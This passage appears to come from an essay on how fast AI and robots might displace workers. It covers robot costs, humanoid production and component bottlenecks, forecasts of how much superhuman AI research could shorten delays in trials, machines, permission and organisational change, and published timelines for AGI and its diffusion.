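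Using the production methods of 2017 makes the estimated doubling time too long in some ways and too short in others. Production now uses offices, canteens and vehicle cabs that robots wouldn't need, and owners choose machines that save expensive labour. Binder estimates that adapting existing methods to cheap robot labour could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. However, the tables combine many products into each industry and measure them in dollars, so they wouldn't show a shortage of one robot joint if the rest of the machinery industry had plenty of capacity.

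Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so most natural resources could become much more expensive to extract without stopping growth. Oil is the exception, because an economy a few times larger would use up the cheap reserves. At the costs forecasters expect for 2030, switching entirely to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.5, and switching entirely to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4.

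The planner is less realistic, because it knows that full automation has arrived, invests in every industry in the right proportions, and never builds a factory that lacks parts. Real investors would disagree about whether the robots worked, and some would wait. In the 4.3-year result, half of output is invested, whereas private investment in the US is about 18 percent of GDP. If the economy saved 30 percent of output and new capital took a year to start working, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

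The model also assumes that trade stays at today's level and that all additional production happens at home. More imports could speed up the transition, but a country that relied on foreign parts could lose them in a trade dispute or a war. Binder argues that political obstacles won't stop the robots everywhere, because countries that allow them would become vastly richer. That is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last worldwide. It does less to rule out early delays, and delays of several years would matter a great deal to the workers involved.

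### Does a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. The robot's price equals 1,000 hours of pay, so to pay for itself that quickly it would have to work all 168 hours of the week and replace 4.2 full-time workers. In a workshop open 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks.

The result also assumes the robot works as fast as a person. The table shows how long it takes to recover $30,000 at other speeds, ignoring repairs, electricity and supervision.

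| Robot's speed compared with a person's | Works 168 hours a week | Works 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Half | 12 weeks | 50 weeks |
| A quarter | 24 weeks | 100 weeks |

Many factory owners would accept even a 100-week payback, so robots would still make economic sense after these corrections if they are reliable and really cost $30,000. Today's factory models seem to cost more. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTech took in 590.3 million yuan from 921 full-size humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, or roughly $95,000 per robot, including services. A robot at that price, working at half a person's speed, would need 38 weeks of nonstop work to pay for itself, or three years at 40 hours a week. It would take longer where workers earn less than $30 an hour, as most factory workers in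 China do.

### What robots do today

Humanoid robots attract the most attention because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026) to nearly 25,000 (research firm IDC, cited in Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates just over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

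Shipments have continued to grow since then. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) cites Counterpoint figures of more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide between July and September, and more than 38,000 so far in 2026. Most of the increase came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

Few humanoid robots do work that would displace a factory employee. More than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, data collection and research. Another 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics, together about 4,000 robots. By comparison, China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Most are fixed machines that repeat one task, such as moving or sorting parts.

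Hardware prices have already fallen a lot. Modern Robotics lists Unitree's R1 Air from $4,900, its G1 at $13,500 and its H2 at $29,900. The H2's price is almost exactly what Binder assumes. But the buyers are mostly laboratories, schools and entertainment companies, and factories won't benefit from low prices unless the robots can do the work.

Humanoid robots in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS. TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* describes similar limits in UBTech's Walker S2. A person has to change the robot's hands or tools between tasks, and its joints and power supply need improvement before it can work continuously.

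Clothing is harder to handle. *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news service 潮新闻, describes a prototype that loads cloth into sewing machines. The prototype took ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table, and the head of the company that makes it puts its efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a person's. Manufacturers turned down all of the reporter's requests to watch humanoids at work, usually because the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment.

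A robot's speed might matter less than its ability to cope with surprises. Tan Dapeng, an engineering dean quoted in the same report, gives the example of tightening a screw. The robot has to line up the thread, and if a nut is slightly the wrong size, an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by feel. A robot that works at half speed all night could still be profitable, but not if someone has to step in every ten minutes.

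Developers hope to solve this with more data, which is expensive to collect. Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes a training centre in southern China with more than 100 humanoids, where a dozen trainers in headsets guide some of them through tasks such as sorting crates and making coffee. A beginner may need 300 attempts to record one usable movement, and an experienced trainer about 50. Staff told Reuters that the centre depends on subsidies and has no clear way to make a profit. Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics company, said that much of what the industry demonstrates is performance presented as work.

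These results come from 2026 robots, and their control software is improving. Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Large employers are also ordering or planning to install robots that can't yet match people. The carmaker BYD planned to install more than 20,000 of its own humanoids in 2026, and a sewing-machine company ordered 2,000. If carried out, these plans would give developers much more practice data from real factories, though they aren't evidence that robots have replaced anyone.

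### Which parts are scarce?

If robots suddenly became good enough to do physical work, manufacturers would run short of some components long before others. Actuators, the units that move each joint, are the largest cost, and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that they depend on one of the least developed groups of suppliers.

An actuator usually contains a motor and a reducer, a set of gears that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) compares the world's output of each component with the number a humanoid needs. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six, so that is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Existing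 buyers won't give up their entire supply, so the practical limit is lower, and more dexterous hands would lower it further.

Other components are less scarce. Current production of servo motors would supply about 4.5 million humanoids. Factories make around 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, so a million robots needing 2 kilowatt-hours each would use only 0.1 percent of that. Batteries limit how long a robot can work between charges much more than how many robots companies can build.

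McKinsey lists the permanent magnets used in motors among the parts that humanoid robots share with electric cars. Robot makers can therefore buy from an existing industry, but they have to compete with carmakers for its output. China has a large share of the capacity for several of these shared parts, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*.

That gives the Chinese government influence over how fast other countries can build robots. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for certain large robots, integrated joints and robot software. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots, robot joints* (2026) reports weight thresholds of 65 to 80 kilograms, so small consumer models are exempt. The rules on joints and software may matter more, because foreign manufacturers such as Tesla rely on Chinese suppliers. Exports can continue under licence,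 but nobody yet knows how freely the government will grant licences. Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell after the announcement.

None of these shortages has to be permanent. Making reducers requires precise machining but not the ultra-clean factories needed for chips, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. They think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

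Suppliers will invest on that scale only if they expect buyers. *Physical AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that component makers earn slim margins and that each robot company wants different parts. Investors have also become more cautious. Modern Robotics cites figures showing that monthly investment in China's humanoid sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October. Chibo Tang, an investor, told Fortune (2026) that companies can't really begin mass production while the robots have so few uses.

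### How many robots by 2030?

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual tasks and demand surged at the end of 2027. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though Western companies could convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, roughly 40,000 people to build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

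They also looked at how quickly production grew during earlier surges in demand. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with wartime urgency and enormous government spending.

The table compares their estimates with a forecast from IDC (2026) that doesn't assume a sudden surge. The last two columns convert one year's production into full-time jobs. The lower figure assumes robots that work 40 hours a week at half a person's speed, and the higher one assumes robots that work nonstop at a person's speed.

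| Humanoid production in 2030 | Robots a year | Jobs, slow robots on one shift | Jobs, fast robots day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC's forecast | 510,000 | 0.26 million | 2.1 million |
| Clearly achievable after a surge in demand | 1.5–3 million | 0.8–1.5 million | 6–13 million |
| Plausible if reducer production expands aggressively | 5–10 million | 2.5–5 million | 21–42 million |
| Only if things go unusually well | Over 15 million | Over 7.5 million | Over 63 million |

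Billions of people do physical work, so even the most optimistic row covers only a few percent of their jobs. But 42 million jobs would be a huge loss if the robots were concentrated in a few industries or countries. The surge estimates also describe the rate of production at the end of 2030, about three years after robots become capable, and production could keep growing rapidly after that.

Two things could make displacement faster than the table suggests. First, Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion without help from superintelligent AI or large numbers of robots that build robots. Second, many jobs don't need a humanoid. A delivery company would buy self-driving vans instead of robots to drive ordinary ones, and existing car plants could make those vans without waiting for more humanoid robot parts. Truck and taxi drivers could therefore lose work years before plumbers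 and care workers.

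## Could superhuman researchers remove the delays themselves?

The estimates of robot production in 2030 assume that people plan the factories. The argument for rapid displacement assumes that AI would soon plan them instead, and would also look for better gears, shorter trials and easier ways to connect an insurer's databases. Millions of AI researchers would then be working to shorten every delay described so far.

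### Cotra's forecast

In one of the boldest versions of this claim, quoted by Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra forecasts near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Anyone who could build such a spacecraft could presumably also build a robot that repairs wiring or looks after a patient overnight.

*Not all short timelines are created equal*, from Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter Cotra edits, offers a way to compare such forecasts. Its baseline is the average pace of progress in batteries, materials, robotics and other physical technology over the past 20 years. It assumes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and compares forecasts by how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would then bring.

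On the fast view, AI spends months improving its own software until it far surpasses any human. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, but then makes centuries of progress within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the factories and power stations its chips depend on, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who worry less about AI expect neither, and think automated science would speed up research only modestly or just keep it from stagnating.

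The fast view depends on an argument about obstacles:

1. AI that does all AI research soon becomes far better than human experts.
2. Better experts can find ways around obstacles that stop other people.
3. Nobody has shown that the main obstacles have no way around them.
4. So superhuman AI would probably get past them quickly.

A commenter makes the third point in a LessWrong discussion of an essay by Dario Amodei, *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace*, doubting that anyone can be confident there are "0 ways to speed them up or circumvent them". This is a fair reply to someone who calls an obstacle permanent, but the conclusion also requires the way around it to be quick, which the third point does not show. If the way around took eight years, most workers would still keep their jobs during that time.

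Cotra seems to expect quick routes around the delays. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she gave a 5 percent chance that AI would beat the world's leading expert in every field by the end of the year, and a 2.5 percent chance that AI would be self-sufficient by then. Self-sufficient here means that AI and machinery could keep growing if every human died. She expected the second to come mainly through the first, so her numbers imply roughly even odds that if the first arrived, the second would follow within months. The even odds apply to an unusually fast scenario, but self-sufficiency is also a far stricter test than displacement, because an economy could lose half its jobs long before it could run without people.

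History offers evidence for both sides but doesn't settle the question, because machines have never done all the research. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, a summary of an interview with Cotra, describes the disagreement. People who expect slower change think that others always predict a revolution and are always wrong. People who expect faster change reply that economic growth was about 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC and has already sped up enormously, so today's 2 percent isn't a ceiling.

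### How hard are the technologies?

Epoch AI accepts that automated research could produce AI far better than today's experts, but doubts that a shortage of excellent researchers is the main thing holding technology back. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe no matter who does the work, so development time depends on the technology as well as on the researchers. Epoch AI finds that almost nobody has worked out how hard particular future technologies would be for AI to develop.

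It proposes a three-step method. A researcher picks a technology and defines it exactly, states assumptions about the AI (how many workers, how fast, with what equipment), and then estimates how long development would take. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, whose industrial model appeared in the discussion of robots. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double its capacity in weeks.

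Epoch AI argues that forecasters can start from a weaker assumption than superintelligence, such as a billion AI workers as good as top human experts. This is its answer to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. If those workers could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the forecaster at least learns which extra ability the fast view depends on.

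Engineers have sometimes made such predictions well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make a point and that the failures might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky was also predicting only what was possible, while a forecast of jobs for rocket engineers would have had to predict the 41-year delay too.

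The technologies to study for displacement are more ordinary than spacecraft. Someone could ask how long a million expert AI engineers would need to develop a robot hand that can change a dressing, costs $5,000 and lasts five years. Cotra raises a similar question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. They discuss whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether engineers don't know how. If they don't, more researchers would help a great deal, but if the hand is just too expensive, the delay depends more on factories and buyers.

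### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay, Amodei suggested a more general way to think about this, using the marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return to an input, such as labour or land, is the extra output from adding a little more of it. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task, how soon it helps, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

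*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, lists five limits that Amodei identified: experiments take time, some problems need data that don't exist yet, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws can't be broken. Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That tenfold speed-up would be enormous, but it is much slower than the fast view predicts.

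Suppose a new product needs 3 years of thinking and 7 years of trials. If AI makes the thinking t times faster and the trials u times faster, the product takes 3/t + 7/u years.

| Speed of thinking | Trials take 7 years | Trials take 3.5 years | Trials take 0.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | 6.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 times faster | 7.3 years | 3.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times faster | 7.03 years | 3.53 years | 0.73 years |

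Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 7.03. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speedup, and even instant thinking would leave 7 years of trials. Halving the trial time as well brings the total to 3.53 years. To finish within a year, AI would have to make the trials at least seven times faster, however quickly it thought.

*The future will be weirder than that* supposes that some technologies would take people up to 500 years to develop, and divides by a hundredfold speed-up to get about five years. This estimate holds only if AI makes every part of the work a hundred times faster. If thinking took up 30 percent of the 500 years and AI sped up nothing else, the work would still take about 350 years. As Epoch AI argues, nobody knows the real percentage for nanotechnology.

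The example treats thinking and trials as separate, which is unfair to the fast view. Better thinking can change which trials a company runs and how many it needs, if any.

### How much faster could research go?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a model. (Benjamin Jones is a different economist from the Jones of the weak-link model.) Research consists of many tasks, and the speed of progress depends on all of them:

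speed of progress ∝ (average of rⱼ^θ)^(1/θ)

Here rⱼ is the amount of work done on task j, and θ measures how much a slow task holds back the rest. It is related to σ, the elasticity of substitution in the earlier model, by θ = (σ − 1)/σ, so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5. A research team spends a fixed budget on people and machines in the way that gives the fastest progress.

With θ at −1, if AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, research can become at most 1/k² times as fast, where k is the share of today's research spending that goes to the remaining tasks. In the US, about two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to machines, buildings and materials. If machines became infinitely productive but took over no human tasks, k would be two-thirds and research would be at most 2.25 times as fast.

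That calculation is generous, since the last third also pays for telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings, which software doesn't make free. The table compares the generous case with one in which half the spending on machines and materials produces no more than it does today. Jones gives the figures of 225, 4, 2.25 and 1.4 in the first, second and fourth rows, except for the 2.25 on the right of the second row. That figure and the rest of the table follow from the same formula.

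| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Limit if all machines and materials become free | Limit if half of them don't improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times as fast | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | No limit | 36 times |

The share of tasks AI can take over matters most. Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. In the generous case, that requires AI to take over a little more than half of the human tasks. If half the machines and materials don't improve, it requires about 78 percent. A data centre full of geniuses that could do only a third of researchers' tasks would fall well short in both cases.

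These bottlenecks are much weaker than sceptics sometimes suggest. If AI and robots did every human task and half the equipment stayed as it is, research could still go up to 36 times as fast. At that speed, a century of progress would take about three years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade, which needs only a tenfold speed-up.

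The value of θ comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They compared how teams' results varied with their members and found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. A slow machine or a long trial may hold research back more or less than a weak colleague does, so the estimate is only a rough guide to AI's effect on research.

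Jones also points to research tasks that already take almost no effort. A computer does in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy hasn't advanced nearly that fast. A more recent example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jones says it radically improved one important task without speeding up drug design as a whole very much. This is his judgement, not a measurement. It is good evidence that a brilliant tool can leave a field's overall pace nearly unchanged, but weak evidence about AI that could also do most of the other tasks.

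The model measures progress per dollar, which favours the fast view because a team that saves money on thinking can buy more of everything else. That money can buy more laboratories, but seven laboratories can't finish a seven-year trial in one year.

### Sorting the delays

A useful way to judge the claim is to ask what would end each delay.

| What is missing | Example | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
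| Knowledge | Engineers can't make a robot hand as good as a person's | A discovery or a better design |
| Data from trials | Doctors don't know whether a drug is safe after two years | Observing patients |
| Machines | There are too few gears for robot joints | New factories, or a design that doesn't need the gears |
| Permission | A state doesn't let AI prescribe heart medicine | A decision by people with the authority to make it |
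| A changed organisation | Every insurance claim still waits for the same signatures | Managers and staff working differently |

Products often face several of these delays at once. Lee notes that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. The software now works, but Waymo still needs cars, factories and approval in each new place.

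### Missing knowledge

Superhuman researchers would help most here. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, from papers in *Nature*. Both did in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months of reading, forming hypotheses and interpreting data. Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

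Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mostly because their software is poor. If she is right, the main obstacle to automating physical work is also missing knowledge, and better software could make existing robot bodies useful, much as it did for self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, since a human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and skin that heals after a cut. Similarly, engineers have built planes that outperform birds in some ways, but they can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Lee grants that a smart enough AI would probably find an answer, but thinks the answer might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

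Some knowledge isn't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. An AI that had read every textbook could face the same problem.

Cotra gives two answers. The first is that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating such valuable work is profitable. The second is that a more capable AI could do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes. The first answer assumes that factories will adopt AI before the knowledge is needed. The second is stronger, but practice takes time in the physical world. If a batch of chips took three months to make, ten rounds of full production would take two and a half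 years. But AI could test some individual steps much sooner, and might need only three rounds where a person needs ten.

### Data that only trials supply

Blekhman argues that the pace of most biomedical research depends on how long experiments take, not on reading and forming hypotheses. Cells have to grow, and researchers may have to breed mice for months and then wait for them to age before a disease appears. If the tasks AI speeds up take 5 percent of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.

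Superhuman researchers could still do a great deal about trials, most easily by running fewer that fail. Suppose every drug candidate needs a seven-year trial and one in ten works. A company that tested them one after another would need 70 years on average to find a working drug. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in two, it would need 14. But however good the predictions were, testing the drug that works would still take seven years. A company that can afford to test many candidates at once already needs only about seven years, so AI would mostly save it money.

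The last trial can also get shorter without any change in biology. Of its seven years, researchers spend perhaps three observing patients and four waiting for money, approvals and volunteers. If AI and better organisation cut the waiting to six months, the trial would take 3.5 years, half as long, as in the example above. To shorten it much further, researchers would have to observe patients for less time.

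One way to do that is to measure an early sign of illness, such as high blood pressure, instead of waiting for heart attacks. Another is to simulate the patient. Superhuman researchers would presumably find better signs and build better simulations. But someone has to check that the sign predicts the illness, or that the simulation matches real patients, and the first check needs patients who have been followed for long enough. Old medical records can supply some of that evidence immediately, but they contain nothing about a kind of drug that nobody has taken. Reed makes a similar argument about jobs that AI can't learn in a sealed data centre.

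The start-up Capable says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The speed came largely from an in-house animal laboratory, protocols approved in advance and vets on standby. That supports Blekhman's view that better models alone don't speed up science. It also supports the view that superhuman researchers could remove delays themselves, because people removed these delays with known methods once fast drug design made it worth the effort. However, the data come from cells and mice, and a drug also has to work in people.

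Laboratories also limit which ideas get a proper test. A reader of Blekhman's essay notes that Robin proposed an experiment with fresh retinal cells and material from light-sensing cells, but that the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads, which were quicker to get. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, most will wait or go untested.

### Missing machines

Intelligence can reduce the number of gears an economy needs, even though it can't make the gears itself. Binder's minimal solar power system is one example. Lee suggests a more modest one, in which people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs if robots are cheap and reliable but have clumsy hands.

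Lee is more worried about repairs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth having, even if it can do the job. He expects it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. He is cautious partly because of Starship, whose delivery robots already worked well when he saw them six years earlier. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still are not, though the company has grown a lot. Lee suspects that the need for repairs and human help, along with low profits, slowed their spread.

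A million AI engineers could probably make that elbow motor last longer. To learn whether it lasts five years, they could run it day and night under heavy loads, as engineers do now, and get a good estimate in months. Research could therefore greatly shorten the delay caused by wear. But it would help with Starship's thin profits only if it made the robots cheaper to run.

Cotra thinks AI might skip conventional robots by directing people and machines in a laboratory to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These would need few factories, so the growth rates for robots would no longer apply. This is the most radical way to overcome the lack of machines, and Epoch AI's complaint matters most here because nobody has estimated how many experiments it would take. Cotra says only that she can't give it a very low probability.

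If no such technology arrives, Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest, such as loading a robot, unloading a self-driving truck or climbing a pole. This could still displace most workers in an occupation. If each remaining person looked after 20 machines, a company would need 20 times as many customers to keep its whole staff.

### Missing permission

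An AI can write an application in minutes, find every relevant precedent, and design the trial most likely to satisfy a regulator. It might also persuade officials to change the rules, as the AI Futures Project expects. But regulators may have good reasons to wait. Utah's acne pilot, for example, has fixed stages because the state wants to see what happens to patients, which a better-written application wouldn't show.

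Opponents of automation could use AI to persuade people too. A doctors' association that opposes AI prescriptions, for example, could use the same models to find objections, draft lawsuits and campaign for a ban. An AI that could talk any official into anything would also alarm many governments, which might respond with stricter rules.

Faster research can make the wait for approval longer. Suppose an ethics board can review 200 proposals a year, and AI helps researchers send it 600. After one year, 400 proposals will be waiting, and a new one will wait two years. Blekhman sees something similar in academic publishing, where it now takes months just to find people willing to review a paper. The board could shorten the queue by using AI to review proposals, if its members and the law allowed it.

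Grants take 12 to 18 months from application to award, according to Blekhman, and most proposals need years of revision. Funders could shorten this without any new science, and could have done so before AI. That they haven't suggests the obstacle isn't a lack of ideas. Someone who expects AI to remove such delays could reply that a year's delay to a drug that AI designed yesterday may seem far less acceptable than a year's delay to one that took a decade to find.

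### Organisations that have to change

Blekhman expects science to repeat the history of office computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains arrived only in the late 1990s, after firms had changed how they worked. In a recent study of executives, about 90 percent of firms reported that AI had not measurably changed their productivity in the past three years.

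That record concerns tools that people had to learn to use. A superhuman AI could plan the reorganisation, rewrite the software overnight, train each employee individually and predict who would object, but it could not make a head of department agree to close the department. It may also wrongly predict how customers will react, and the firm would have to try the change to find out.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption in the industry that builds AI by more than a couple of years after the AI is capable enough. It isn't a heavily regulated industry that deals directly with consumers, its culture favours new technology, and AI companies can take over the work of slow suppliers. Anthropic's rapid shift to AI that works with little supervision supports her view.

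But her argument covers only a small part of the economy. If chip designers and data centres automate within two years, AI will become cheaper and more plentiful for everyone else, but a hospital will not necessarily reorganise any sooner. An AI company could apply the same approach elsewhere by starting its own insurer or accountancy firm, though this is harder in industries where customers, licences and buildings matter more than software.

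### Do the solutions meet the same delays?

Anything that removes a delay also has to reach the people who need it. Suppose superhuman researchers invent a simulation within weeks that halves the length of drug trials. Regulators could still take four years to compare it with real trials and accept it.

| When the company starts work on its drug | Total time |
|---|---|
| Now, without the simulation | 7.03 years |
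| Now, switching to the simulation after four years | 5.5 years |
| After regulators have accepted it | 3.53 years |

The company that starts now has about three years of trials left when the simulation becomes available, which the simulation cuts to a year and a half. Only later drugs get the full benefit. The table assumes that a company can switch to the simulation halfway through a trial, which regulators may not allow.

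Each solution has to get through its own delays only once. After regulators accept the simulation, every later drug can use it. Capable likewise built its animal laboratory once and can now test one design after another. Delays to the solutions therefore slow progress much more in the first few years after superhuman AI arrives than in the decades that follow. All of this is consistent with predictions of an utterly different world by 2050, but not with predictions of one within a year or two.

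Work on different delays can also happen at the same time. While regulators study the simulation, other AI researchers can design better robots and engineers can build chip factories. The total wait then depends on whichever necessary solution comes last, and adding researchers to the others doesn't shorten it.

Jones describes a further obstacle for the whole economy, which he calls a double bottleneck. Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields hold back total output. This is a good reason to doubt that economic growth would rise tenfold. It protects individual workers less, because a translator can lose work to better translation software even if no other field makes progress.

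### Why office work is different

Planned Obsolescence expects that AI that has improved itself would learn new skills, including how to control robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. After that, Cotra thinks, automating the production of AI would mainly require installing it in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. For most office work, the machines are already in place. An AI that settles insurance claims, for example, needs a computer, a connection to the insurer's records and perhaps a telephone line.

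Trials can be much quicker too. To be 95 percent confident that an AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, an insurer would need to see it handle about 30,000 cases without one. With enough chips, the insurer could run the AI on 30,000 old claims in a day and compare its answers with what happened. For the same confidence in a robot, a care company would need 30,000 nights with patients. With 100 robots, that would take about ten months, and the company would first have to find 100 patients or families willing to take part.

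| What may be missing | To automate an insurance claims handler | To automate an overnight carer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How to judge unusual claims | How to judge a patient's condition, and how to lift and wash the patient safely |
| Data from trials | Mostly in the insurer's records | Mostly from real nights with patients |
| Machines | Chips | Chips and a reliable robot |
| Permission | Auditors and the insurance regulator | The care regulator, patients and families |
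| A changed organisation | New rules about who approves a claim | New night shifts and emergency procedures |

Jones reaches a similar conclusion about research. He expects that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where almost all the work is thinking, but the gains might be modest in drug development or particle physics. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this well, since the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours did not have to wait for laboratory experiments.

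However, past records aren't enough to test an AI for office work. An insurer's old claims can show how the AI would have handled last year's customers, but fraudsters will change their methods once they know a machine reads the forms. The records may also leave out what the handler learned on the telephone. The insurer would therefore still want to try the AI on a small share of new claims, which might take months.

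Even so, the case for fast displacement is considerably stronger for claims handlers than for carers. Superhuman researchers could plausibly remove most of the technical delay in office work, because that delay comes largely from missing knowledge and from tests that a computer can run. The remaining delays come from managers, regulators, customers and the supply of chips. An insurer can put off adopting AI only while its competitors do the same.

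Office jobs also differ in how soon people notice mistakes. A bookkeeper's error usually shows up when someone compares the accounts with the bank statement, so an employer could find out within a few months whether an AI is reliable. Bad pension advice may go unnoticed for thirty years. Pension advisers could therefore keep their jobs longer than bookkeepers, even if an AI could do both jobs equally well.

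## How long might the delay last, and would job losses then come gradually or suddenly?

Bookkeepers might lose their work years before pension advisers do, so no single estimate of the delay fits every job. Some forecasters have tried to estimate the delay for office work as a whole, while others give only a date by which AI could do the work.

### What do the forecasts measure?

In June 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He separately estimated a 25 percent chance that the diffusion gap after AGI would last less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it would last less than ten. He started from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where it was invaluable, and halved that figure because AI had so far spread faster. He attributed almost all of the chance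 of a gap longer than ten years to regulation.

If the two estimates were independent, there would be a one in sixteen chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and the gap is shorter than three years, in which case AI would be doing half of knowledge work before 2031. The real chance is probably higher, because AI that improves very quickly could also help firms install it.

Alexander's co-authors seem to expect a shorter lag. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a company automates coding in March 2027 but keeps the model to itself. In July it releases a cheaper version, and firms almost stop hiring programmers. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) suggested to Kokotajlo that most jobs would be safe "for 18 months", and Kokotajlo agreed. Neither said when the 18 months would begin. They ended in November 2026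 if counted from the interview, but would end in September 2028 if counted from the automation of coding in the scenario. Douthat bet that robot plumbers would take five to ten years to go from a finished design to mass production. Kokotajlo expected this to go substantially faster, because governments competing with China would cut red tape.

In the group's latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows its development. They brought their dates forward mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, so any doubts about that estimate apply to their forecast too.

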